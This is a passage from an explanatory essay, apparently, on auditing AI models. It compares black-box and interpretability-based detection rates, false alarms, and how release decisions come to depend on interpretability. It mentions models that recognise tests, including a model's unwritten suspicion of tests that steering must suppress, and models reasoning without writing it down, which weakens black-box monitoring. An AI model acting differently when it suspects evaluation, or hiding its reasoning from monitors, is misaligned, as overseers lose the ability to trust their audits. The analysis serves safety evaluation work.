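| White-box methods catch nothing new | 600 | 0 | 300 |

Suppose black-box methods catch 70% of 1,000 problems and a white-box tool catches 60%. Together they could miss none of the problems or as many as 300, depending on how much their catches overlap. A developer who knows only the white-box tool's catch rate therefore knows little about how much it would add. A tool that catches only 20% of the problems could add more if black-box methods miss all the problems it catches, because the combination would then miss only 100.

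There is evidence that black-box and white-box methods share some failures but not all. In AuditBench, both kinds of tools failed on the models that were hardest to audit. But NLAs detected suspicion of tests that Claude Opus 4.6 had not put in writing. The methods probably share more failures when a flaw is rare or hard to recognise, and fewer when a model has information internally that it leaves out of its text.

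The layered plan's advantage is clearest when interpretability fails completely. The developer then misses 30% of problems, the same as with black-box methods alone, while a developer who relied only on white-box methods would miss all of them. Even if white-box methods work and catch 60% of problems, a developer who relies only on them misses 40%, more than in any row of the table.

Adding a layer also adds false alarms. If each kind of method wrongly flags 5% of sound models, independently of the other, the developer will have to investigate

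1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%

of them. It could cut this to 0.25% by acting only when both methods raise an alarm, but if their catches are also independent it would then catch only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of problems, fewer than with either method alone. It is usually better to investigate any alarm and keep the most expensive responses for alarms that further evidence supports.

### How a layer can become a necessity

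A developer can start with a layered plan and end up depending on interpretability without deciding to. Suppose its safety standard lets it miss at most 30% of problems, and white-box methods always catch 30% of what black-box methods miss. As models get better at reasoning without writing their reasoning down, the black-box catch rate falls.

| Black-box catch rate | Missed by black-box methods alone | Missed by both | Can the developer justify release? |
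|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 21% | Yes, with or without white-box methods |
| 60% | 40% | 28% | Only with white-box methods |
| 50% | 50% | 35% | No |

In the middle row, the developer's methods and standard have not changed, but the plan is now interpretability-dependent. Lindsey's update suggests that something like this may be happening at Anthropic for some purposes. The team has lowered its research ambitions while the company has come to need the team's tools more. If Anthropic can no longer trust an alignment test unless researchers suppress the model's suspicion, a case for release that rests on that test also depends on steering, even if no one understands much of the network.

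A developer in the middle row could return to the first row by repairing its black-box methods, for instance with training that makes visible reasoning more informative. A developer in the bottom row could also improve its white-box methods, which would have to catch at least 40% of what black-box methods miss to bring the total back to 30%. The decision to release would then depend on that 40% catch rate, which researchers can measure with confidence only for flaws they already know about.
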